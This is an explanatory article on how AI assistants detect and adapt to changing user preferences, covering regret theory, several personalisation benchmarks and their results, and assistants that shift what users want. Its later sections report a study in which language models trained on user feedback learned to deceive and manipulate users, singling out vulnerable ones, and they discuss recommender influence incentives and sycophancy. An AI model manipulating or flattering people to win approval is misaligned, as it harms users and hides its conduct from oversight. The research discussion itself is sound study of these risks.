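*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a learner that discounts old evidence must keep retrying every option, because earlier trials gradually count for less. With a memory of 14 answers, the assistant would have to serve a dish once every 14 nights to keep the equivalent of one fresh observation of it. Doing this for nine neglected dishes would take up 64% of Ruth's dinners.

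The assistant could check only when its predictions begin to fail. *PEARL* takes this approach across many users, and its regret bound grows with the number of users whose preferences have shifted, not the total number of users. If its running average of errors keeps 90% of its value at each step, the bound allows up to seven interactions to detect a shift. This works when Ruth stops liking curry, but not when she comes to like lasagne more, because the assistant makes no predictions about dinners it never serves.

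Offering Ruth a choice often does less harm than the regret formula implies, because the formula counts both options and she eats only one. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) distinguishes this "strong" regret from "weak" regret, which is zero whenever at least one of the two options is the best. The assistant can therefore show curry beside a different challenger each week without adding weak regret, as long as curry remains Ruth's favourite. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes a method of this kind for changing preferences, in which the current champion faces one challenger until either has enough wins, and the loser joins the back of the queue. Ruth still has to make a decision every night, which is part of the work she wanted the assistant to take over.

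Corrections can replace most checks if they name what Ruth would have preferred. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* proves that if each correction identifies the right action, a learner need make only about one mistake per change in preference. A learner that gets no feedback after acting has losses proportional to time. If there are two dishes and Ruth's preference changes once in a year, on an unknown date, that learner's best plan is to switch dishes halfway through the year, which would be wrong on about 91 nights on average. But Ruth may not correct the assistant for choosing a curry she still enjoys, even if she would now enjoy lasagne more.

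Trial offers suit dinners because dinners are frequent and a bad one matters little. Ruth takes perhaps two holidays a year, so an assistant that booked the wrong one to test whether her tastes had changed would spoil half of that year's holidays. For decisions like that, the assistant should show her the alternatives or ask before booking.

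## Language-model assistants that serve one person for months

A language-model assistant learns about Ruth mostly from conversation, where she rarely rates anything or compares two options. Suppose she says in January that she loves long dinners in noisy restaurants. In April she asks for help announcing her daughter's birth, and in May she asks where to take two friends for dinner. She never says her taste in restaurants has changed, but a good assistant would at least suspect it.

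### Four ways to carry a preference forward

The simplest design puts the whole history into the model's context, the text it reads before replying. Nothing gets lost, but the model has to infer that the birth in April affects the remark from January. Long histories may also not fit. The simulated histories that Jiang and colleagues built from a month of engagement data average about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per user.

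Retrieval searches the history for passages that resemble the current request and shows the model only those. Some methods match words, while others compare numerical representations of meaning. When Ruth asks about dinner, either kind would probably find her remark about noisy restaurants but miss the birth announcement because it doesn't mention food.

A language model with written memory takes short notes on each conversation as it arrives, such as "likes lively restaurants". A note stays the same until something prompts the model to revise it. If the user has a baby, the model may record the birth in a separate note about her family and leave the restaurant note unchanged. If the model does revise the restaurant note, it may erase the old preference and any record of why it changed.

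An assistant can also update its notes from feedback. If Ruth complains that the restaurant was too loud, it corrects the note, but it keeps acting on the old one until she says something. Developers can also train the model itself on her feedback, but then they must decide how quickly to discount older feedback.

### Twenty-five models and an outdated answer

Li and colleagues built HorizonBench to test whether models detect changes like Ruth's. Each simulated user comes with six months of conversation, about 163,000 tokens on average. When a life event changes some of the user's preferences, the event comes up in a short conversation that doesn't state the new preferences. Those preferences sometimes appear in later conversations.

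The benchmark contains 4,245 questions about 360 users, and 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. Each question offers five possible replies to the user's latest message. If the user expressed a preference that later changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference.

In one example, a restaurant owner called Mei Ling wants stories and gentle imagery when she needs support after a break-up. After her restaurant has a fire and later wins a heritage award, she comes to prefer step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The correct reply gives her three steps for the next day, rather than a story based on her old preference.

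Random guessing would score 20%. The 25 models scored as follows.

| Developer | Models and accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 (52.8), 3.7 Sonnet (47.8), Opus 4 (45.1), Sonnet 4.5 (34.0), 3.5 Haiku (32.5), Sonnet 4 (32.2), 3.5 Sonnet (29.8), Haiku 4.5 (23.0) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (41.2), 3 Pro (40.9), 3 Flash (25.8), 2.0 Flash (24.7), 2.5 Pro (22.8), 2.0 Flash-Lite (20.9), 2.5 Flash-Lite (19.5), 2.5 Flash (15.7), 3.1 Flash-Lite (15.1) |
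| OpenAI | GPT-4o (24.6), GPT-4.1 (19.5), o3 (16.5), o1 (16.0), o4-mini (15.3), o3-mini (14.9), GPT-5 (13.5), GPT-5 mini (12.5) |

Five open-weight models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families scored between 11.6% and 17.1% on a subset of the questions.

These scores alone are weak evidence about drift. All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the averages were close, at 25.1% and 27.9%, so most of the difficulty comes from something other than change.

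The models' choice of wrong answer is more informative. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% would be the outdated one. The average was 29.2%, all 25 models were above 25%, and the excess was statistically significant for 23 of them. The average model gave the outdated reply to about 22 in 100 questions about changed preferences, compared with the 19 expected if errors were evenly spread.

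Three language models wrote the conversations, and even this small excess comes almost entirely from those by o3. The outdated reply accounted for 38.2% of errors in o3's conversations, 25.7% in Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 24.6% in Gemini 3 Flash's. Something peculiar to how o3 wrote its conversations or answers could explain much of the average.

In other tests in the same study, a larger share of errors matched the old preference. When the user had last expressed the preference no more than two weeks before the question, the outdated reply accounted for 47.7% of errors. Forgetting over a long history therefore can't be the whole explanation.

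Repeating the new preference did not reliably help either. The new preference appeared more often than the old one in about two thirds of the histories. In the histories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, models answered correctly 21.5% of the time when the new preference appeared more often and 29.2% of the time when the old one did.

### Stating the change in one sentence

Li and colleagues also tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions about changed preferences. They first gave the models the full history, then only the conversations that expressed the old or new preference or mentioned the life event, which cut the median length from 117,000 tokens to 5,300. In another version, they added a sentence in which the user stated the new preference.

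| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so finding the evidence was not the models' main problem. Stating the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 points for Gemini 4 Argon (3 to 19). On the histories written by Gemini 3 Flash, where the 25 models had not given an excess of outdated answers, it raised accuracy by 24 and 16 points respectively. The failure to infer a change therefore occurs on these histories as well as o3's.

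The added sentence named the new preference, so a model could have matched its wording to one of the replies. To check this, Li and colleagues tried a paraphrase that conveyed the preference without naming it and an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an inbox. The paraphrase raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 16.9 points, while the irrelevant sentence barely changed it. Gemini 4 Argon gained 6.7 points with the paraphrase and 4.6 with the irrelevant sentence, a difference too small to show that the paraphrase's meaning caused the improvement.

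Even when the change was stated, GPT-6 Astra chose the wrong reply about half the time, so it also has trouble choosing a reply that fits a known preference. Some of the replies may be ambiguous. When the two models named the preference reflected in a single reply, their answers matched the benchmark's label about 82% of the time.

### Why search and notes did not help

Every retrieval method lowered the scores of all five models in this test. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 52.1% of the questions about changed preferences correctly with the full history, but only 40% to 43% when it read ten retrieved turns instead. The histories average about 4,300 turns, so retrieving more than ten might give better results.

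A life event seldom resembles the question it bears on, so a search tuned to find similar text can be slightly worse than chance at finding evidence of a change. Word matching found the conversation about the event for 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%.

Li and colleagues also tested Mem0, a system in which a language model writes memories as conversations arrive. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with these memories and 19.3% with the full history. Both scores are about chance level, so the comparison shows little about the memories' quality.

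The note-taking test in the table is more informative. Each model read only the relevant conversations, wrote up to 400 words of notes, and then answered from those notes. Its instructions were to record any preference that had changed and why. Gemini 4 Argon scored 16 points lower than when it read the conversations directly, and its share of outdated answers rose from 23.5% to 31.5%. Poor search can't explain the drop, because the model already had the right conversations. The notes probably left out details that didn't seem important until the question was asked.

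### Simulated users and designated answers

Simulating users gives every question a known answer, but doesn't show whether real people would change the same way. After a fire, Mei Ling might prefer short tips to a three-step plan, or she might want stories more than ever.

Li and colleagues checked whether people would infer the preference the benchmark marks as correct. For 60 questions, three annotators saw the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had said about the life event, then picked one of five possible preferences. The majority agreed with the benchmark on 86.7% of the questions, and all three did on 42 (70%). The 25 models still averaged only 29.9% on those 42, so ambiguous changes don't explain the low scores. But the annotators had an easier task, because they knew which preference to consider and which conversation mattered.

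Their agreement also doesn't show how often such events change real people's preferences. The study of planned events suggested that each related preference had only about a 4% chance of changing. In HorizonBench, a language model wrote each event to fit the preference changes, so the event is stronger evidence of a change than an ordinary new experience. An assistant that updated as readily as HorizonBench rewards could be wrong about Ruth more often than one that waited.

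The way the questions were selected also lowers the scores. Li and colleagues gave five models 45,006 candidate questions without the full history and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This removes questions with an obvious right answer, but it also favours questions where the obvious answer is wrong. A model that relies on what most people would want can then score below 20%, as GPT-5 did even on unchanged preferences. When only three of the five models had to be wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The original 52.8% therefore comes from unusually hard questions, and the best assistants would probably serve Ruth better than it suggests.

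Stale answers still made up 54.3% of the errors under the looser rule, perhaps because there were fewer other tempting replies.

### Asking, acting and storing corrections

In HorizonBench, a model has to pick a reply without asking the user questions or learning whether it was right. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* tests PAHF, an assistant that can ask questions and receive corrections. When PAHF receives an instruction, it searches its notes about the user. If the notes don't make clear what to do, it asks the user a question and stores the answer before acting. If the action is wrong, the user corrects it, and a language model decides whether the correction contains anything worth storing. If so, PAHF rewrites the most similar existing note or, if none is similar enough, adds a new one.

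Suppose a user called Kate tells PAHF that her favourite drink is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and PAHF brings her Coke. She says she prefers tea when sleepy, so PAHF records the exception. Later she starts to prefer coffee when sleepy, but PAHF brings tea until she corrects it.

The experiment simulated 40 people who asked a household robot for objects or told it to put things away, and 20 people who shopped online. The assistants, which ran on GPT-4o, learned each person's preferences over repeated rounds and were then tested without feedback. Next, the experimenters changed every person's profile and repeated the learning and the test. To find out which kind of feedback mattered, they also tested versions that could only ask questions or only receive corrections, as well as versions with no memory. The table shows the share of test tasks that each version got right.

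| Version | Household, before switch | Household, after switch | Shopping, before switch | Shopping, after switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF (both) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Before the switch, the versions that could ask questions started with far fewer mistakes. The version that received only corrections started badly but improved quickly. After the switch, the version that could only ask questions improved very little during learning. It rarely asked anything, because its outdated notes seemed to answer every question. PAHF and the corrections-only version recovered quickly, with nearly identical learning curves, though PAHF made the fewest mistakes overall.

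In the household tasks, outdated notes were worse than none, since the questions-only version scored 9 points below the version without memory. The shopping results are less clear-cut, because the questions-only version scored much higher after the switch than before it. Questions alone can therefore still be useful after a change.

In the household test after the switch, PAHF scored only half a point higher than corrections alone, well within the margin of error. Most of the gain came from corrections, which the simulated users supplied after every mistake. In the shopping tasks, they even named the product feature that was wrong. Ruth, however, might not correct her assistant after a disappointing dinner.

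The simulated users also didn't give accidental corrections. If Ruth taps the wrong button or complains because she is tired, an assistant that rewrites its notes after one correction will replace a good note with a bad one. The assistant could wait for several corrections, as CUSUM does with surprising answers, but it would then serve more bad dinners after a real change.

### Models recognise a good reply but don't write one

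Ruth might not want an assistant to act immediately on a change it has only inferred. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked people which kind of reply they preferred when a user's preference was established, uncertain, or revised (new evidence contradicted what the user had said before). Three annotators judged each of the 500 dialogues, which were spread across five languages.

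Annotators chose a reply that acted on the preference 90.4% of the time when it was established, but only 8.5% of the time when it was uncertain. In uncertain cases, they otherwise mostly preferred an open question, a check that the preference still held, or a choice of options. For revised preferences, they split fairly evenly between an explicit update (26.2%), a check (24.6%), a choice of options (23.0%) and an open question (20.0%). But they judged single dialogues, and someone asked such questions every evening may have less patience for them.

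Dey and colleagues then tested eight models on 25,006 turns of conversation with 250 simulated users. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro and four smaller open-weight ones. In one test, the model chose one of four replies, two of which were acceptable, so guessing would score 50%. In the other, the model wrote its own reply, and a panel of language models judged whether its main approach was acceptable. The table shows the average share of acceptable replies.

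| Evidence about the preference | Chosen from four replies | Written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% |

The models recognised a suitable reply much more often than they wrote one. They mainly acted on the known preference in 59% of their replies when the preference was uncertain and 52% when it was revised. GPT-5.4 did best, with 62% of its replies acceptable when the preference was uncertain and 68% when it was revised.

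Telling the models which preferences were established, uncertain or revised changed the share of acceptable replies by less than one point on average. Stating the change produced large gains in HorizonBench, where the added sentence gave the new preference and the model only had to choose a reply. In this experiment, the labels indicated only that a preference had changed, and the models had to decide to ask or check. When the experimenters told them which approach to take, they followed the instruction 95% of the time.

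Worked examples in the prompt raised the share of acceptable replies by 4.7 points for revised preferences but lowered it by 3.4 points for established ones. The examples made the models more cautious in general without teaching them when caution was needed.

Training worked better, with ordinary reinforcement learning raising the average for the four open-weight models from 48.0% to 55.5%. Dey and colleagues then added a reward based on the model's internal activity as it began a reply. A simple classifier predicted from this activity which approach the model was about to take, and the reward was higher when the prediction matched what people preferred in that situation. This raised the average to 65.5%. But simulated users accepted only 48.0% of the replies, up from 43.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning, so a better approach did not always produce a satisfactory reply.

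HorizonBench and the benchmark by Dey and colleagues reward different behaviour. Suppose the assistant suspects that Ruth now prefers quiet restaurants. HorizonBench would give credit only for acting on the new preference, while the other benchmark would also give credit for asking her about it. Asking is usually safer for a dinner with friends, since it takes a few seconds and a wrong guess could spoil the evening.

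### Long sequences of tasks

*VitaBench 2.0* gives assistants a series of tasks for each of 56 simulated users. Between tasks, new conversations and records of purchases and searches may show that a preference has changed. For example, one user who likes fruit tea remarks that only watermelon still tastes refreshing and asks for that flavour from then on.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, completing 50.3% of tasks on average with the full history. It succeeded in all four attempts on only 33.7% of tasks. Its average fell to 45.4% with written memory and 43.0% with retrieval.

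Written memory improved the average for 14 of the 27 model configurations, mostly weaker ones that may have struggled with the long history. Of the nine configurations that completed more than 40% of tasks with the full history, eight did worse with written memory and all nine did worse with retrieval. Better models seem to benefit more from the details that a summary or a search leaves out.

Success generally declined over the first ten tasks, both with the full history and with memory. Outdated preferences may be part of the reason, but histories also got longer, and errors in memory accumulated.

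Supplying each user's true current preferences raised the Claude models' average only from 46.0% to 51.2%. An assistant that tracked Ruth's preferences perfectly would therefore still leave many of her tasks unfinished or wrong. The models also did badly on tasks that required them to notice missing information, where the Claude models averaged 27.4%. For example, before ordering coffee for someone who avoids caffeine later in the day, a model had to notice that it had not been told whether the meeting was in the morning.

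In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) study preferences that change more than once. A simulated user might enjoy strenuous hikes, then avoid hiking after an injury, and later take up gentle walks. The benchmark's preference section has 505 questions about ten long conversation histories. Some questions require a model to combine up to ten pieces of evidence about how a preference developed.

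Xu and colleagues argue that memory systems often keep only the latest state and so lose information that may become relevant again. Their remedy, EvoMem, adds a permanent log to an existing memory. Whenever the assistant revises a note, the log stores the old version, the new one, the reason and the evidence. When a request comes in later, the assistant retrieves related log entries along with its current notes. For Ruth, an entry might record that she stopped going to noisy restaurants when her daughter was born, which would give the assistant a reason to ask about them again in a few years.

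EvoMem's measured benefit is small so far. Across EvoArena, which also covers software and command-line tasks, agents averaged 39.6%, and EvoMem added 1.5 points. It added 3.7 points to a stricter score for whole sequences of related tasks. On the preference questions, it helped most when the answer depended on a series of changes or on several scattered preferences. A log records only the revisions the assistant makes, so it can't help if the assistant never notices a change.

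### Mistaking a passing mood for a change

An assistant can also update too readily. If Ruth asks for "nothing heavy on Thursday" and the assistant chooses salads for a month, it has mistaken a one-off request for a new preference. Making an assistant quicker to notice real changes could easily make this error more common, so a benchmark needs to measure both.

HorizonBench tests only indirectly whether a model mistakes a passing remark for a change in preference. Because 41% of its questions concern unchanged preferences, a model that always inferred a change would lose points. But the wrong answers to those questions are just contrasting preferences, and none is designed to catch a model that gave a passing remark too much weight.

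The household tasks in the PAHF experiment come closer, because each simulated person has ordinary preferences and exceptions for particular situations. An assistant that recorded "Kate likes tea" instead of "Kate likes tea when she is sleepy" would bring her the wrong drink at other times. Kate makes the distinction easier to learn by giving her reason. If Ruth says only "not curry tonight", the assistant has to guess whether to record a new taste, an exception or nothing.

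*VitaBench 2.0* adds irrelevant actions and short-lived fluctuations to its users' records. An assistant that treats this noise as lasting change may fail later tasks, but its overall success rate doesn't show whether it updated its view of the user's preferences too readily or too slowly.

Dey and colleagues label two errors of this kind: asking about something the user has already made clear, and acting on an unsupported assumption, which includes inventing a change. In one example, a user with an Android phone asks for another way to set up an automation, and the assistant wrongly replies that the user seems to be giving up Spotify for YouTube Music. When preferences were established, about 17% of replies were unacceptable. Each error accounted for about a fifth of those, or roughly 3% to 4% of all replies in that state. Continuing to act on a doubtful or outdated preference was far more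 common in the other two states.

About 10% of the simulated users in that benchmark never change their preferences, so they could serve as a control group. A separate score for these users would show how often a model infers a preference change that did not happen, but Dey and colleagues do not report one.

The labels can also record a one-off exception as a lasting change. One of the simulated users, Beverley, normally books three-star hotels. While planning a university reunion, she says that she might "push the boat out a bit" but hasn't decided. The benchmark records her preference as changing from three stars to four at that point. A real person might want a better hotel for the reunion and go back to three stars for the next cricket weekend.

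When they build their simulated users, Jiang and colleagues separate lasting preferences from short-term intentions, such as an interest tied to a trip or a purchase. They treat an isolated contradiction as noise. Their scoring rule requires about 20 explicit actions, such as likes or saves, to support a lasting preference, but only three to support a short-term intention. They chose these thresholds by trial on their own data, so they may not suit an assistant that sees Ruth choose one dinner a night.

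Their benchmark also tests whether models use personal information when it is irrelevant, inappropriate or repetitive. Adding memory reduced this problem in some models and worsened it in others. The problem overlaps only partly with updating too readily, because an assistant can mention Ruth's love of curry too often even if she still loves it.

A direct test would use two simulated users who have the same history and make the same remark, such as "nothing spicy tonight". One would go back to curry the next day, and the other would gradually stop eating it. The assistant should treat both alike at first, and the test could measure how many wrong dinners each user gets before the assistant adapts.

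## How an assistant can cause the changes it is tracking

What the assistant serves Ruth can change what she wants, even if nobody designed it to do so. The trackers, change detectors and regret bounds described so far assume that her preferences change independently of what it serves.

Suppose Ruth's taste for spice is a number from 0 (bland) to 1 (very hot), and each dinner moves it 5% of the way towards the spiciness of the dish. (The 5% is invented to keep the arithmetic simple.) Her taste starts at 0.3. Because of a fault in its recipe data, the assistant serves her a dish at 1 every night. Her taste after $n$ dinners is then

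$$x_n = 1 - 0.7 \times 0.95^n$$

which comes to 0.335 after one dinner and about 0.75 after 20.

The assistant's records would show steady improvement, even though it has served the same dish for 20 nights and only Ruth's taste has changed. The gap between the dish and her taste shrinks from 0.7 to 0.25. If the assistant also predicts her taste each night from her taste the night before, its error falls from 0.035 to 0.013.

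Dynamic regret is just as misleading here, because it compares each dinner with Ruth's taste that night, and the assistant's own dinners produced that taste. The best dish each night is the one that matches her taste, so the regret is the sum of the nightly gaps. It reaches 9 after 20 nights and never exceeds 14, however long this continues. The average per night therefore approaches zero, which theorists normally require of a good learner.

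A much weaker push can have the same result. Suppose the assistant knows her taste exactly but always serves a dish 0.1 hotter than she likes, because mild recipes are scarce. Its error stays at 0.1, which looks harmless, but her taste rises by 0.005 a night and reaches 0.75 after 90 nights. Anyone who read the record would see her preferences drifting gradually and the assistant following them closely.

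### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that takes such reactions into account. Let $f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the loss in round $t$, which may depend on everything the learner has chosen so far. The usual static regret changes only the current choice and keeps the past as it was:

$$\max_{b}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t) - f_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},b)\right]$$

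Policy regret compares the learner with what would have happened if it had made the other choice from the start:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right] - \min_{b} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(b,\dots,b)$$

Suppose the first restaurant the assistant books gives Ruth food poisoning, and she hates every restaurant meal for the remaining 364 evenings of the year. The usual regret for those evenings is zero, because by then no restaurant would have pleased her. Policy regret counts all 364, because a different first booking would have avoided them. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can even keep its usual regret low by finding a choice that makes every alternative look bad in the next round.

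The same example shows that no learner can guarantee low policy regret in general. If the assistant knows nothing about the two restaurants, there must be one that it picks first with a probability of at least 50%. If that restaurant is the bad one, the expected loss over the year is at least 182, and nothing the assistant does later can reduce it.

A guarantee is possible when the effects of a choice wear off. If tonight's loss depends only on tonight's choice and the previous $m$, the learner can repeat each choice for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, where $\tau$ is larger than $m$, and learn only from the batch's average loss. Most of that average then reflects one choice and not what came before it. If the original learner has regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the batched version has policy regret of at most

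$$\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau$$

The first term is the regret from having fewer separate choices to learn from. The second is the regret from the start of each batch, when earlier choices still matter. For a learner whose usual regret grows with the square root of time, the best batch length gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

This guarantee is useful only if Ruth's memory is short. If EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, chooses between two dishes for 365 nights, the bound already exceeds 365 when her reaction depends on the previous five dinners. In the spice example, about 10% of a dinner's effect remains after 45 more dinners. If the assistant ignored that remainder and treated her memory as 45 dinners long, the bound would be useless for about nine years.

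Policy regret has a second limitation: it scores each history by the preferences that history produced. If the assistant had always served dishes at 0.3, Ruth would have had no bad dinners, so the policy regret of always serving dishes at 1 is at most 14, as is the dynamic regret. That is at most 0.04 a night over a year. Policy regret therefore reveals influence that makes Ruth harder to please, but barely reflects influence that makes her easier to please.

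### When changing the person pays

The faulty recipe data changed Ruth by accident. An assistant can also change a person because doing so improves its score. To analyse this, Carroll and colleagues use the dynamic-reward decision process, or DR-MDP. It has a set of external states $s$, such as what is in the fridge, and a set of possible conditions $\theta$ of the person. When the assistant takes action $a$, the next state and the person's next condition follow the probabilities

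$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

and $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the reward that a person in condition $\theta$ assigns to that step. The same dinner can therefore have one value for Ruth in January and another for Ruth in June, and the assistant's actions help determine which June version of her exists.

Influence is defined relative to the inaction baseline, which is the probability of each possible sequence of $\theta$ if the assistant had always done nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This definition does not require intention, so even an objective that rewarded only random behaviour would have an influence incentive if random behaviour happened to change people.

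In the spice example, always serving dishes at 1 influences Ruth, but the objective of matching her taste gives the assistant no incentive to do it. Serving dishes at 0.3 would have scored perfectly and left her taste unchanged.

The incentive appears if the assistant can serve only bland dishes at 0 and hot ones at 1. To keep Ruth's taste near 0.3, it would have to serve a hot dish on about 30% of nights. The gap between dish and taste would then average 0.42 a night, or 153 over the year. If it served only bland dishes, the gaps would add up to no more than 6, because her taste would soon fall to match them. An assistant that minimised her dissatisfaction would therefore shift her taste towards bland food.

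Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whose recommender can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Under his original views, he values being shown a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he values being shown another one at 100. If the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, the totals are as follows.

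| Number of steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is to keep showing them. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have an objective of this form, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Bob's original self objects to every step of the policy, including those he would later enjoy. The eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare give different answers about whose view should count.

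### Long and short horizons

Carroll and colleagues proved that long horizons create influence incentives in a simple class of DR-MDPs, where the person starts with one reward function and can acquire a second. The setting is finite and has no randomness, one action causes the change, and nothing can reverse it. If the best average reward per step after the change exceeds the best average without it by some fixed margin, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward causes the change.

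The change reduces reward once, while the total gain from it grows with every further step. If moving Ruth to a diet that is easier to cater for lost 30 units of reward at first and then gained 0.1 a night, the assistant would break even after 300 nights. It would therefore change her diet if it optimised over several years, but not if it optimised over a month.

The theorem compares the rewards of two versions of the same person, and an assistant's data may not support that comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model, choices reveal only differences between rewards at one time, so Ruth's choices before and after a change can't show whether she is better off. Ratings do indicate how high a reward is, but six out of seven may mean something different to her once her tastes have changed. Training would use the ratings anyway, so if Ruth simply rated more generously after the change, the assistant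 would have an incentive to change her even though she enjoyed her dinners no more than before.

Rewarding the assistant only for the next step would protect Bob as long as he has his original views, because the first conspiracy theory lowers the reward by 100. But some influence raises the reward immediately. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement now but makes the reader distrust later recommendations. Suppose a trusting reader gives an honest headline 5 points and clickbait 8, and a reader who has just been misled gives everything 1 point at the next visit. A system that considers only the present visit picks clickbait. Over two visits, however, starting with clickbait earns 9 points, while starting with an honest headline earns 13 if the second headline is clickbait.

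The best plan still uses clickbait at the last visit, because the resulting losses come after the planning horizon ends. A system that looks two visits ahead and makes a new plan at every visit never reaches the last visit of any plan, so it doesn't use clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a system that plans further ahead can also find slower strategies, such as building a habit that keeps people watching.

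No single horizon length is safe, as another example from the same paper shows. Doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. Influence earns less in total than doing nothing over horizons of up to 5 steps, more over horizons of 6 to 15, and less again from 16. A designer who shortened the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would create an incentive to influence the person.

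### When the answers change but the preference doesn't

These models show what could happen to people, and experiments show what does happen. But many experiments measure only what people say or write, which can change while their preferences stay the same.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separated the two by fixing the reward. They taught participants the scoring rules of a game in which a vehicle collects points and drives to a goal, then asked them to compare pairs of short paths. One path might have collected more points so far, while the other made better progress towards the goal. Some participants saw each path's points so far, and others saw how far each path fell short of the best possible play. Both groups, of about 40 people each, followed the number they saw more closely than a control group did.

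Training people to apply one of the two standards had a similar effect, with ten people in each group. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers significantly towards points so far, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" didn't significantly shift them the other way. The results on wording are preliminary because those groups had only nine people each.

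For Ruth, the corresponding questions would be "Which dinner was better?" and "Which was the better choice?" A highly rated restaurant on a bad night could be the better choice but serve the worse dinner. If a software update replaced one question with the other, her answers might shift overnight, and a change detector would report a new preference even though only the question had changed.

Showing people a prediction of their answer can also shift the answer. In a 2003 experiment on the film site MovieLens, Cosley and colleagues showed users false predictions of how they would rate a film, and the users' ratings moved towards the predictions. An assistant that tells Ruth "you'll love this" before asking her to rate a dish therefore makes her rating more likely to match its prediction, whatever she thinks of the dish.

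Writing tools make this problem worse, because the assistant writes much of the text that expresses the user's opinion. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, a 2026 study of 1,501 British adults, participants gave their opinions on political propositions and an AI model turned them into paragraphs. The researchers asked participants to edit each paragraph until it reflected their view, but participants changed only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those changes were small. An assistant that learned people's opinions from such text would partly be learning from its own output.

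*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI help changed both what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. To find out how this happens, its researchers analysed 1,291 writing sessions and interviewed 19 writers. People often read the AI's suggestions before working out their own ideas, and then built on those suggestions. They didn't notice the influence and felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. Ruth's own account is therefore unlikely to settle whether the assistant has influenced her.

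Feeds can affect people without presenting an argument. *Constructive Alignment* describes an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the selection of posts they saw shifted the emotions they expressed in their own posts. But this is again evidence of influence on what people wrote, and someone may match the tone of a gloomy feed without feeling or wanting anything different.

### Training on users' approval

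An assistant trained on people's answers can learn to change those answers if doing so earns it a higher score. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users to get good feedback. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, models learned to recognise and target them while treating the rest normally. Extra safety training and automated judges helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

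Those users were programs, so the result shows what training can produce but not how people would react. Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user, partly answer that question. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises one in which people became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes after talking to an agreeable model. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. In another, sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right. Because people's approval rose along with the model's influence on them, a developer who trained on approval would also be rewarding that influence.

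### Chatbot trials that lasted weeks

The best evidence on preferences themselves comes from randomised chatbot trials that ran for several weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it warmer and more friend-like or colder and more formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions, which the participants talked to briefly every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

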